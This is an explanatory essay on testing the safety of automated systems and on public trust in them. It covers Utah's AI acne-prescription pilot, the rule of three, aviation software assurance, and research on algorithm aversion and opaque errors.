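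In October 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first-time prescriptions for acne. Doctors gradually loosen their supervision, approving every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviewing decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checking a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

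Published accounts of the later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly sampling in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company, describes reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third. The company also says two physicians, not one, approve each prescription in the first stage, and a physician will always review cases involving side effects.

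To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. Nolla says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

A sample of 100 patients can't reliably separate good systems from slightly worse ones. An AI with a true agreement rate of 96% would still have about a 21% chance of scoring below 95 on its first 100 patients, and one with a true rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time. Agreement also doesn't prove the AI is right. A physician who sees its recommendation first may accept a reasonable choice that they wouldn't have made themselves, and both may miss the same skin disease.

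The last stage would be slow to catch a serious fault. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong, a 10% sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of the errors.

The pilot's main protection is probably its narrow scope. The AI can select only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs and has longer review stages. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The drugs include treatments for diabetes and depression, and a mistake with these could do far more harm than a poor choice of acne treatment.

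The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some state rules for Nolla's AI for 12 months, but it explicitly states that this is not an endorsement, and Utah has not certified that the AI is safe. The agreement also bars the company from using its terms of service to avoid liability for harm caused by the AI's decisions, which removes one reason to demand more of a machine than of a doctor. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can't waive federal law and asks whether the system needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as a medical device.

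### The rule of three

If none of the first 500 patients has a serious adverse event, how rare must such events be? There is a simple way to answer this. If each patient independently has a probability p of a serious event, the probability that n patients have none is

(1 − p)^n

The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

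(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, if none of 500 patients has a serious event, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%. The Utah pilot could therefore pass its safety target even if the true rate were one in 200. Passing would be fairly weak evidence about an acne cream, which doctors would already expect to be much safer than that.

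The rule also gives the amount of testing needed to support a claim.

| Claim to be shown | Testing needed, with no failures |
| --- | --- |
| No more than 1% of decisions are wrong | 300 decisions |
| No more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |
| No more than 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles | About 240 million miles |

A hospital could complete the first test in a few weeks. The second would take 1,000 aircraft more than 340 years of continuous flying. The third is based on the US road death rate for 2023, and Waymo's 50 million miles are about a fifth of the distance required.

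Even a good system can fail such a test. Human drivers would cause about three deaths on average over 240 million miles. A car five times as safe would average 0.6, which gives it a 45% chance of at least one death. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 380 million miles, though it wouldn't show that the car was dangerous.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND did the best-known version of this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used an earlier death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so they needed 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring how safe a car is takes more driving than showing that it is no worse than a human driver. They calculated that to estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles,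 which would take 400 years, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars were safe just by driving them before selling them. Fleets have since grown, and at the same speed, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But a company would normally run that many cars only as a commercial service, so passengers and other road users would be taking part in the test.

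Counting a more common kind of harm shortens the test. Human drivers in the four cities that IIHS studied had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, so about two million miles without one would show that a self-driving car was no worse. That result is weak evidence about deaths, though, unless the car's injury crashes are about as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

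Showing that software meets the aviation limit is particularly hard. Engineers can use years of experience with similar valves to estimate how often a valve will fail, but a new flight-control program has no such history, and its faults come from design mistakes rather than wear.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered the possible ways around this. Adequate testing would take far too long, as the rule of three shows. A developer could instead test the program, fix each fault found, and extrapolate from the growing gaps between failures. But the extrapolation would run far beyond the data, and each fix creates a slightly different program that might contain a new fault.

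The remaining option is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that the correct versions can outvote a faulty one. If three versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, two would rarely fail together. However, programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and showing that failures are independent at such low rates would itself take an impossible amount of testing. Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method could establish the reliability that such software needs.

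Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. If an assessor starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, and a program has run for t hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is about

t ÷ (t + s)

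A program that has worked for 1,000 hours thus has an even chance of working for another 1,000, and only a 10% chance of working for another 9,000. To be confident that it will work for a billion hours, the assessor would need either much more than a billion hours of testing or strong reasons other than testing to believe that the program is sound. An assessor who relies on such reasons should be able to state them and explain why they justify so much confidence.

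Regulators also accept evidence besides test results. The FAA's 1988 guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A*, noted that the regulation required manufacturers to show compliance "primarily by analysis". Engineers diagram the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident and calculate its probability from the failure rates of individual parts. For complex electronics and software, they also use what the FAA calls development assurance. They check that the requirements are right, that the program meets them, and that its parts work together. The checks are more thorough when a failure would be more serious. In some cases, a mathematical proof can replace part of the testing.

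This increases confidence that the software has few faults, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. A claim that a catastrophe is "extremely improbable" therefore combines a calculated failure rate for the hardware with a judgment about the software. The FAA acknowledges that a calculation alone is usually insufficient, and that meeting the one-in-a-billion figure doesn't help if experience shows that the failure can happen.

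The judgment can be badly wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. The US Congress later told the FAA to make manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance implements that instruction.

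### Whether future cases resemble the tests

These calculations assume that a system's future cases will be like the ones it was tested on. Suppose a triage system makes no mistakes on 300 patients, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at 1%. A second hospital then adopts it, and 10% of the patients there are of a kind absent from the test, such as people who describe their symptoms in another language. If the system gets all of those patients wrong, its error rate at the second hospital could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. A larger test at the first hospital would not have revealed the problem.

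The cases must also be independent. Three hundred photographs of the same ten moles are much closer to ten trials than to 300. Rerunning a deterministic program with the same input and state gives no new evidence about its error rate.

Updates cause a similar problem. A self-driving car may get new software every few weeks, and miles driven with the old version are good evidence about the new one only if the changes haven't introduced new faults. The count would never reach 240 million miles if a regulator restarted it after every update, but never restarting it would give a rewritten system credit for its predecessor's record. Developers can reduce the problem by rerunning old tests on each new version and releasing it to a few cars first, but someone still has to judge how much of the earlier record should count.

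## How people react when they see an automated system make a mistake

Regulators can judge a system on thousands of test cases, but most users judge it on the few decisions they see. If one of those is clearly wrong, many users go back to a human, sometimes one who makes more mistakes. Psychologists have studied this reaction mainly by letting people watch a model make forecasts and then asking them to bet on it.

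### Betting on a model after watching it

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They saw details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how successful each had been, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details.

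The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first group got no practice. The second made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each one. The third watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true answers. The fourth made 15 forecasts and saw the model's forecasts next to their own. Everyone then made ten more forecasts. Before starting, they chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten, and they earned $1 for each counted forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

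The other studies varied this design:

- Study 2 put all 206 participants in the group that saw both forecasters, and tried three ways of paying them.
- Studies 3a and 3b, with 410 and 1,036 people online, used a different task. Participants ranked US states by how many airline passengers departed from them, with ten practice forecasts and one paid one.
- Study 4 asked 354 people to choose between the model and a participant from Study 1, instead of between the model and themselves.

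The table shows the share of people who bet on the model in two of the studies. The first four rows come from *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, which rerun the analysis on the original data. The figures in the last row follow from the published test statistics.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model, business students (Study 1) | Chose the model, airline passengers (Study 3b) |
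| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither forecaster | 65% | 54% |
| Only their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
| Only the model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |
| Both, and the model did better | 31% | 45% |

Most people bet on the model unless they had seen it perform, in which case most bet against it. Seeing their own mistakes made no significant difference to how they bet. In Study 1, confidence in the model fell from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale among people who had watched it, while practice barely changed people's confidence in themselves.

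Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it at all, and this difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it. Relying on themselves instead of the model lowered people's average earnings slightly, by 40 cents in Study 1 and 20 cents in Study 3b.

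Some of the lost confidence was reasonable, because the admissions model was weak. Its average error was 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for participants and about 25 for a guess of "50" for every applicant. The airline model was much better, with an average error of 4.4 ranks, compared with 8.3 for participants and about 12.5 for always guessing the middle rank. People also reacted less strongly to it. Seeing the airline model perform reduced the share who chose it by 14 percentage points in Study 3b, compared with 40 for the admissions model in Study 1, although the two studies also differed in their participants and payments.

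People had also expected far too much of the model. In Study 3b, those with no practice thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. Those who had watched the model estimated about 15.

People's more realistic view of the model doesn't explain why they then chose a worse forecaster. In Study 3b, people who had seen both forecasters expected the model to be off by 6.5 ranks on average and themselves by 8.3, yet 58% bet on themselves. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also chose the human.

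### When people prefer the algorithm

Participants in these experiments who had not seen the model err usually chose it. As Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*, the experiments therefore don't show that people distrust algorithms in general, though other researchers often cite them as proof of this. Logg et al. found in their own experiments that people often give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from other people.

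In one of them, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm simply averaged people's guesses. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

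weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A person who guessed 143 pounds, saw advice of 163 and changed the guess to 152 would have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a weight on advice of 0.45. That was the average when the advice came from the algorithm. When it came from people, the average was 0.30, equivalent to moving from 143 to 149. The researchers found the same preference for the algorithm's advice when people forecast the popularity of songs and when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. Other researchers, asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, expected people to prefer human advice.

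The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. Logg's participants did not watch the algorithm make a series of mistakes before seeing its advice. They could also adjust their estimates partway toward that advice, while Dietvorst's participants had to use the algorithm for all of their paid forecasts or none.

People's reactions also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. People tend to give too little weight to anyone's advice, so someone who prefers their own guess to a model's may do so more from overconfidence than from aversion to algorithms. Logg and colleagues found a weaker preference for the algorithm when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's. They also found that professionals who forecast regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.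 But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because in Dietvorst's Study 4 the alternative to the model was a stranger, and seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it.

The type of task probably matters less than one might expect. Some earlier studies found that people preferred friends' recommendations to an algorithm's for books, films and jokes, which are matters of taste. But people gave the algorithm more weight when predicting romantic attraction, which is hardly a technical problem either. Whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes seems to matter most.

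### The belief that machines don't learn

A mistake matters less if the person or system that made it will learn from it. Dietvorst's participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. But in Study 2, their average error barely fell, from 29.1 percentiles in the practice round to 28.6 in the paid round.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tested whether people trust algorithms less because they think algorithms are worse at learning from mistakes. They told 200 people that either a psychologist or an algorithm was right about personality traits 80% of the time. People trusted the psychologist slightly more (5.0 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale) and rated the psychologist much higher on the ability to learn from mistakes (5.8 against 4.5). The difference in perceived ability to learn statistically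 accounted for part of the gap in trust.

In a later study, 300 people chose between a psychologist and an algorithm, with a chance of a $1 bonus for picking the accurate one. They learned nothing about the psychologist's record. When they learned nothing about the algorithm's record either, 27% chose the algorithm. That share was 51% when they read that the algorithm was right 80% of the time, and 66% when they read that its accuracy had improved from 60% in its first three months to 70% in its first six and 80% in its first year.

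The improving record may have reflected higher recent accuracy as well as learning. If the figures are cumulative and the algorithm made the same number of evaluations each month, it must have been right 90% of the time in the last six months to reach 80% for the year. People would then have good reason to choose it over an algorithm with a constant 80% record, whatever they believe about learning. In another of the studies, however, the same improving record did not raise trust in a psychologist, so people seem to doubt machines' ability to learn in particular.

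Telling Reich's participants about a 20% error rate made them nearly twice as likely to choose the algorithm. Seeing errors had the opposite effect on Dietvorst's participants, who had expected a nearly perfect model, while Reich's may have expected accuracy below 80%. A mistake or an error rate probably lowers trust only when it is worse than people had assumed.

Calling a system a "machine learning algorithm" instead of an "algorithm" raised the share of people who let it judge a work of art for them from 44% to 67%, although they had no evidence that it was any better. A company could therefore win back users by renaming its system without improving it.

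### A chance of being exactly right

People may also prefer human forecasters because humans are less consistent. In 2020, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

Suppose a model's forecasts are always off by four, while a person's are exactly right half the time and off by ten the other half. The person's average error is five, one more than the model's. But if an error of ten feels only one and a half times as bad as an error of four, the person's forecasts feel a quarter less bad on average than the model's.

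Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments in which people preferred, of two models with the same average performance, the one with the better chance of a perfect or nearly perfect forecast, even though it also risked larger mistakes. When the researchers made outcomes harder to predict, participants became more likely to rely on their own forecasts, although the algorithm was still using the best possible strategy. Some did so even though they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

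This preference makes sense where only an exact answer is useful, such as when guessing a safe's combination. It is a bad rule for chest-pain triage, where the largest mistakes do the most harm. It also doesn't fully explain Dietvorst's earlier results. In Study 3b, people generally thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among those who thought so, 55% of the people who had watched the model chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

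### What is customary and what is at stake

In most of these experiments, an algorithm would replace a human, so people may object to the change more than to the algorithm. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) separated the two by varying which method was customary. In one study, 594 people read about a college that tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who later failed to graduate. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of the 30. In a second study, 605 people read about a similar test for finding faulty loudspeakers, in which 12 of 30 went undetected. The table shows how many people would still recommend the method that had made the mistakes.

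| Task | Customary method | Would recommend the human who erred | Would recommend the algorithm that erred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions | Human | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7% | 31% |

When using an algorithm was the usual practice, people no longer favoured the human, and for loudspeakers they favoured the algorithm. They still rated an algorithm's mistakes as somewhat more serious than a human's, so usual practice doesn't fully explain their reactions.

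Participants also had good reasons to be lenient toward the customary method. They read that it had been in use for ten years, that 85% of the field relied on it, and that the organisation depended on it to keep working. A long record is evidence that a method works, and replacing something essential is expensive. The results show that these facts together can outweigh a preference for humans, but not that people favour a method merely because it is familiar.

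In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to choose a less accurate human over an algorithm when a mistake could do serious harm. The researchers told 143 German students that an algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and a human expert 60%, and paid them €4 if the one they chose succeeded. A card draw decided the outcome, so the students could see that the odds were real. In scenarios about driving, medical scans and criminal cases, 49% chose the human, compared with 29% in scenarios about dating, recipes and weather forecasts. Choosing the human reduced a student's expected payment by 40 cents.

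These students had seen no mistakes, so the experiment shows a reluctance to use algorithms for serious tasks, not a reaction to failure. The scenarios also differed in more than seriousness. People are used to computers forecasting the weather, and may not have believed that a self-driving car would beat a human driver, despite the cards. Some of the students' seriousness ratings were also odd, with choosing recipes at 7.9 out of 10 and criminal cases at 8.7. In *To err is human, not algorithmic*, Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) varied the consequences of an algorithm's mistake, such as wrongly denying someone a job or a loan. According to Filiz and colleagues, they found no effect of severity on algorithm aversion.

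### Mistakes that anyone can recognise

All these explanations fail to distinguish obvious mistakes from ones an expert might make. Almost anyone would notice the mistake if a triage system sent home a man with crushing chest pain spreading down his left arm. But even a good doctor might miss a heart attack whose only symptom is tiredness, though that patient is in equal danger.

Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman (2026), in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, call a mistake blatant if even people with limited expertise confidently recognise it. In four experiments, people were less likely to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make such mistakes. Two of the experiments compared blatant mistakes with equally wrong ones that were harder to spot. The blatant ones reduced reliance more, both for a model that estimated quantities and for a large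 language model that answered reasoning questions.

In the same two experiments, participants avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. Some of what looks like a special dislike of algorithms may therefore be an ordinary reaction to apparent incompetence. Another of the experiments, which directly replicated an influential earlier study, suggested that blatant mistakes had contributed to the aversion found in that study.

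The effect was weaker when the researchers boosted participants' expertise, possibly because novices can judge only the easy cases. A novice who sees the system fail one of those cannot recognize its successes on the difficult ones. The conference abstract describing the experiments gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is unclear how much of algorithm aversion blatant mistakes explain.

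If blatant mistakes matter this much, a system's overall error rate poorly predicts how people will react to it. A developer who halves the number of mistakes by improving only on hard cases may gain little trust, because users never noticed those mistakes. Removing a few absurd answers may increase trust much more, even though the system remains almost as dangerous as before.

### When one mistake is enough evidence

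It can be reasonable to abandon a system after a single mistake if that mistake is a sign of a deeper fault. Suppose 10% of triage systems are faulty. A sound system makes obvious errors in 0.1% of its decisions and a faulty one in 5%. Both make more errors on hard cases, the sound system in 5% of its decisions and the faulty one in 8%. An obvious error therefore raises the chance that a system is faulty from 10% to about 85%, while an error on a hard case raises it only to about 15%.

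Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a system is faulty after one error:

chance of a fault = (0.1 × error rate if faulty) ÷ (0.1 × error rate if faulty + 0.9 × error rate if sound)

The same calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 decisions, one from each of 10,000 systems.

| | Obvious errors | Errors on hard cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
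| From 1,000 faulty systems | 50 | 80 |
| From 9,000 sound systems | 9 | 450 |
| Share of these errors that come from faulty systems | 85% | 15% |

One obvious error raises the chance that a system is faulty from 10% to about 85%, while one error on a hard case raises it only to about 15%. Both errors may have harmed patients equally, but the obvious one is much stronger evidence of a fault because sound systems almost never make obvious errors.

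Whether to stop using the system also depends on the alternative. In this example, a sound system is wrong in 5.1% of all decisions and a faulty one in 13%. Suppose the hospital's nurses are wrong in 8%. After an error on a hard case, the system's expected error rate is about 6.3%, which is still lower than the nurses', so the hospital should keep using it. After an obvious error, the expected rate is about 11.8%, and the hospital should go back to the nurses, at least until someone has investigated.

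Radiologists in Copenhagen began to worry about their knee X-ray algorithm after a disagreement over its first patient. Experts often disagree about such X-rays, so this was more like an error on a hard case than on an easy one, and it should have changed the radiologists' opinion of the algorithm very little.

The same reasoning can justify treating a machine more harshly than a person. Competent people make obvious errors when they are tired or distracted. If a good nurse makes an obvious error in 1% of decisions and a bad one in 5%, seeing one such error raises the chance that the nurse is bad from 10% to only 36%. A tired nurse also recovers after a night's sleep, while a deterministic system will repeat its error whenever the same case comes up.

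However, the calculation assumes that the user saw only one decision and it was wrong. Someone who has seen one obvious error in 1,000 decisions should be almost certain that the system is sound, because a faulty one would have made about 50. People who learn about a system from news reports or screenshots hear about the absurd answer but not the thousands of ordinary ones, and a system with millions of users will produce absurd answers every day even if it is sound.

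Bayes' rule doesn't justify rejecting the model, at least for those of Dietvorst's participants who saw it beat them. Depending on the study, they had 10 or 15 of their own forecasts and as many from the model, along with the correct answers. The sample was small, but it favoured the model.

### Studies that find little or no aversion

Algorithm aversion does not appear everywhere. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment in which people evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. However, judging a written answer is different from handing over a decision, and people who can check the content have less need to rely on its source.

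Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, studied how people respond over a series of forecasts when a generally good adviser gives bad advice. Their results did not confirm the aversion that earlier work had reported, but the experiment had only 87 participants and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Researchers define algorithm aversion differently. Filiz and colleagues count only people who reject an algorithm they know to be better, which 39% of their students did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts any failure to follow correct algorithmic advice. By that measure, the rate was 45.1% among the American public and 44.4% at West Point, the US military academy, on rounds easy enough for people to confirm the right answer by eye. These figures don't show whether people would have accepted the same advice from a human, and people often ignore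 good human advice too. A high rate may therefore reflect stubbornness or inattention as much as a dislike of algorithms.

### Winning users back

In Dietvorst's experiments, showing people that a model outperformed them was not enough to persuade them to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports three further studies in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

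Letting people adjust a model's forecasts may make them less accurate, but limiting the size of the adjustments limits how much accuracy can be lost. If people could change each of the admissions model's forecasts by at most two percentiles, its average error could rise from 23 percentiles to at most 25, which is still below the 27 of people's own forecasts. This approach suits numerical forecasts better than yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to send someone to hospital, because those can't be adjusted slightly.

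Evidence that an algorithm is improving also helps. Besides their own experiments with written records, Reich and colleagues describe one by Berger and colleagues in which participants imagined working at a call centre and forecast the number of calls. Participants relied on an algorithm more when they watched its forecasts improve.

A long run of correct decisions should restore trust even if the system isn't improving. In the triage example, it takes about 45 correct decisions in a row to bring the chance of a fault back down from 85% to 10%, and a user who stops using the system after the obvious error will never see them. The developer could restore confidence faster by correcting the cause of the error and showing that the system now handles similar cases properly, but only if someone can find that cause.

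## Why errors that cannot be explained or predicted reduce trust

An opaque error is one whose cause the people affected cannot find and whose recurrence they cannot predict. They cannot tell where the next mistake will occur, whether the same fault has made other decisions wrong, or how to challenge the decision. Each can be a good reason to trust a system less than its error rate alone would suggest.

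### Two systems with the same error rate

Suppose an automated system decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. All its mistakes are on handwritten claims, which anyone can recognise and which make up a tenth of the total. The insurer can send those 100 claims to its staff, who err 4% of the time, and let the system decide the rest. That leaves four mistakes, an error rate of 0.4%.

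The second system's mistakes are scattered, so the insurer can't tell from a claim whether the system is likely to get it wrong. If the insurer sends 100 random claims to its staff, the total falls only from 50 mistakes to 49. The staff would have to check every claim to do much better. The table uses the earlier costs of 1,000 per mistake, 20 per claim for staff time and 1 per claim for running a system.

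| | Mistakes per 1,000 claims | Average cost per claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff alone | 40 | 60 |
| Either system alone | 50 | 51 |
| Scattered mistakes, 100 random claims to staff | 49 | 52 |
| Recognisable mistakes, handwritten claims to staff | 4 | 7 |

The two systems are equally accurate, but the insurer can safely leave nine in ten claims to the first and has no group of claims it can safely leave to the second.

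The example assumes that staff read handwriting as well as they read anything else. If they got 20% of the handwritten claims wrong, 20 mistakes would remain.

### Learning where a system fails

People can use a pattern of mistakes only if they notice it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how easily they do. Online workers watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button that computed the right answer, but they earned nothing for using it. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

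In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. One worker learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before she worked out that colour didn't matter. Workers scored lower when Marvin failed on two combinations of features, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also generally scored lower when the objects had more features.

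Random mistakes were even harder to learn. When Marvin failed on most objects that fitted the pattern and on no others, the share of workers making the best choice rose over time to 100%. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, the share stayed near half. These workers also had less to gain from learning the pattern, since accepting Marvin's advice on the safer objects earned them an average of only 1 cent instead of 4. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which probably makes learning look easier than it is.

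People who understand a system's weakness can sometimes work around it. The 2021 paper *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* describes a combat game in which researchers deliberately made AIs fail in particular situations. In one example, an AI stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who knew this could draw enemies out of that corner. The paper suggests that a less capable AI may make a better partner than a more capable one if it is simpler and more consistent.

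An update can make this knowledge outdated. Bansal and colleagues describe their earlier work, in which a more accurate version of an AI could make people perform worse because it made new mistakes in cases where they had learned to trust the AI. Suppose an update to the insurer's first system cuts its error rate from 5% to 4% but scatters the mistakes. If the staff keep handling only the handwritten claims, the total rises from 4 to 40 mistakes per 1,000 claims.

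Users don't always have to find the pattern in a system's errors themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) discusses telling users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. A warning about handwriting would be enough for the insurer's first system, but there is no equivalent warning for the second.

### Guessing what a language model can do

A language model answers so many kinds of questions that nobody can list all its weak spots, so users have to judge it from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these judgments. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked about the first question again. They collected almost 19,000 responses, using questions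 from 79 standard test tasks.

For most random pairs of questions, a model's answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. Wrong answers changed them more often than right ones. When a model failed an easy question, people tended to lose confidence in its answers to hard ones, but a correct answer to an easy question did little to raise their confidence. This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it can badly mislead people about a language model. Meta's Llama 2, for example, correctly tracked one player through a puzzle about football positions and then got an almost identical puzzle wrong.

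A more capable model can mislead people more. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user may see that the first can do only arithmetic, but assume that the second can do all mathematics. If the user's questions are split equally between the three subjects, the second model will get a third of them wrong, while the first will get none wrong because the user will ask it only about arithmetic.

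The researchers then estimated how well people's expectations matched the abilities of eight real models. GPT-4 matched expectations best when trusting a wrong answer was no worse than doubting a right one. It did worst when trusting a wrong answer was 99 times as bad, the appropriate weight for someone who would use a model only if at least 99% sure of it. But the eight scores at that weight ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so GPT-4's last place means little. The scores also imply that people would have been roughly 60% confident in each model's wrong answers. These estimates rely on a statistical model of people's beliefs, and newer AI models have since overtaken all eight.

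Researchers have continued to study uneven abilities in newer systems. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) examines how task difficulty affects people's response to errors. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of AI error.

### One mistake or many

An obvious mistake may be a sign of a deeper fault, but it doesn't show how many other decisions the fault has affected. Suppose a customer proves that an insurer's system wrongly rejected a claim. The cause might be a smudge on that one form, or the system might be reading 3/12 as 12 March instead of 3 December. In the second case, it may have mishandled every claim from customers who write the day first.

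An insurer that identifies the date fault can recheck the 300 affected claims for 6,000. If it can't find the cause, it has to recheck all 10,000 claims for 200,000 or leave an unknown number of wrong decisions in place. If the fault had affected 3% of all claims, a random sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. But it would contain only about three on average, which may be too few to show what they have in common.

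The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls answers people gain without understanding them "intellectual debt". Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to prescribing a drug that works for unknown reasons and may be dangerous when combined with another drug. Similarly, a diagnostic AI with an undiscovered fault could do more harm once a hospital connects it to another AI that decides who gets a scarce treatment.

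### Arguing with a decision

If an insurer tells a customer that it rejected a claim because the policy had lapsed, the customer can produce a receipt for the premium, but a customer told only that the claim scored 0.31 has nothing to check. Giving reasons can therefore lower the final error rate without changing the system. If the system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and half come from incorrect records that customers would recognise, their complaints could cut the error rate from 5% to 2.5%.

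Patients who want to contest an AI's diagnosis may need more than the reason for it. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* cites an argument that they also need to know how well the AI performs, whether anyone has tested it for bias, and how doctors and the AI share responsibility. European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The paper notes that this could mean a notice that a computer took part, or enough detail to reproduce every significant step. Some of the best systems could not provide that much detail.

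Institutions can also make a simple system look opaque. Nussberger and colleagues describe a Covid-19 vaccination programme that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. The health workers needed to see the formula to challenge it, but they didn't need to understand machine learning.

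### What people would give up for an explanation

Ploug and colleagues asked 1,027 Danish adults to choose between hypothetical hospital AIs that differed in six features. Whether a physician had final responsibility mattered most, with 47% of the total weight in their choices, followed by explanation with 27%. Performance had only 7%. By their average scores, respondents would choose an AI that performed and explained its decisions only as well as a physician over one that performed significantly better but gave no explanation.

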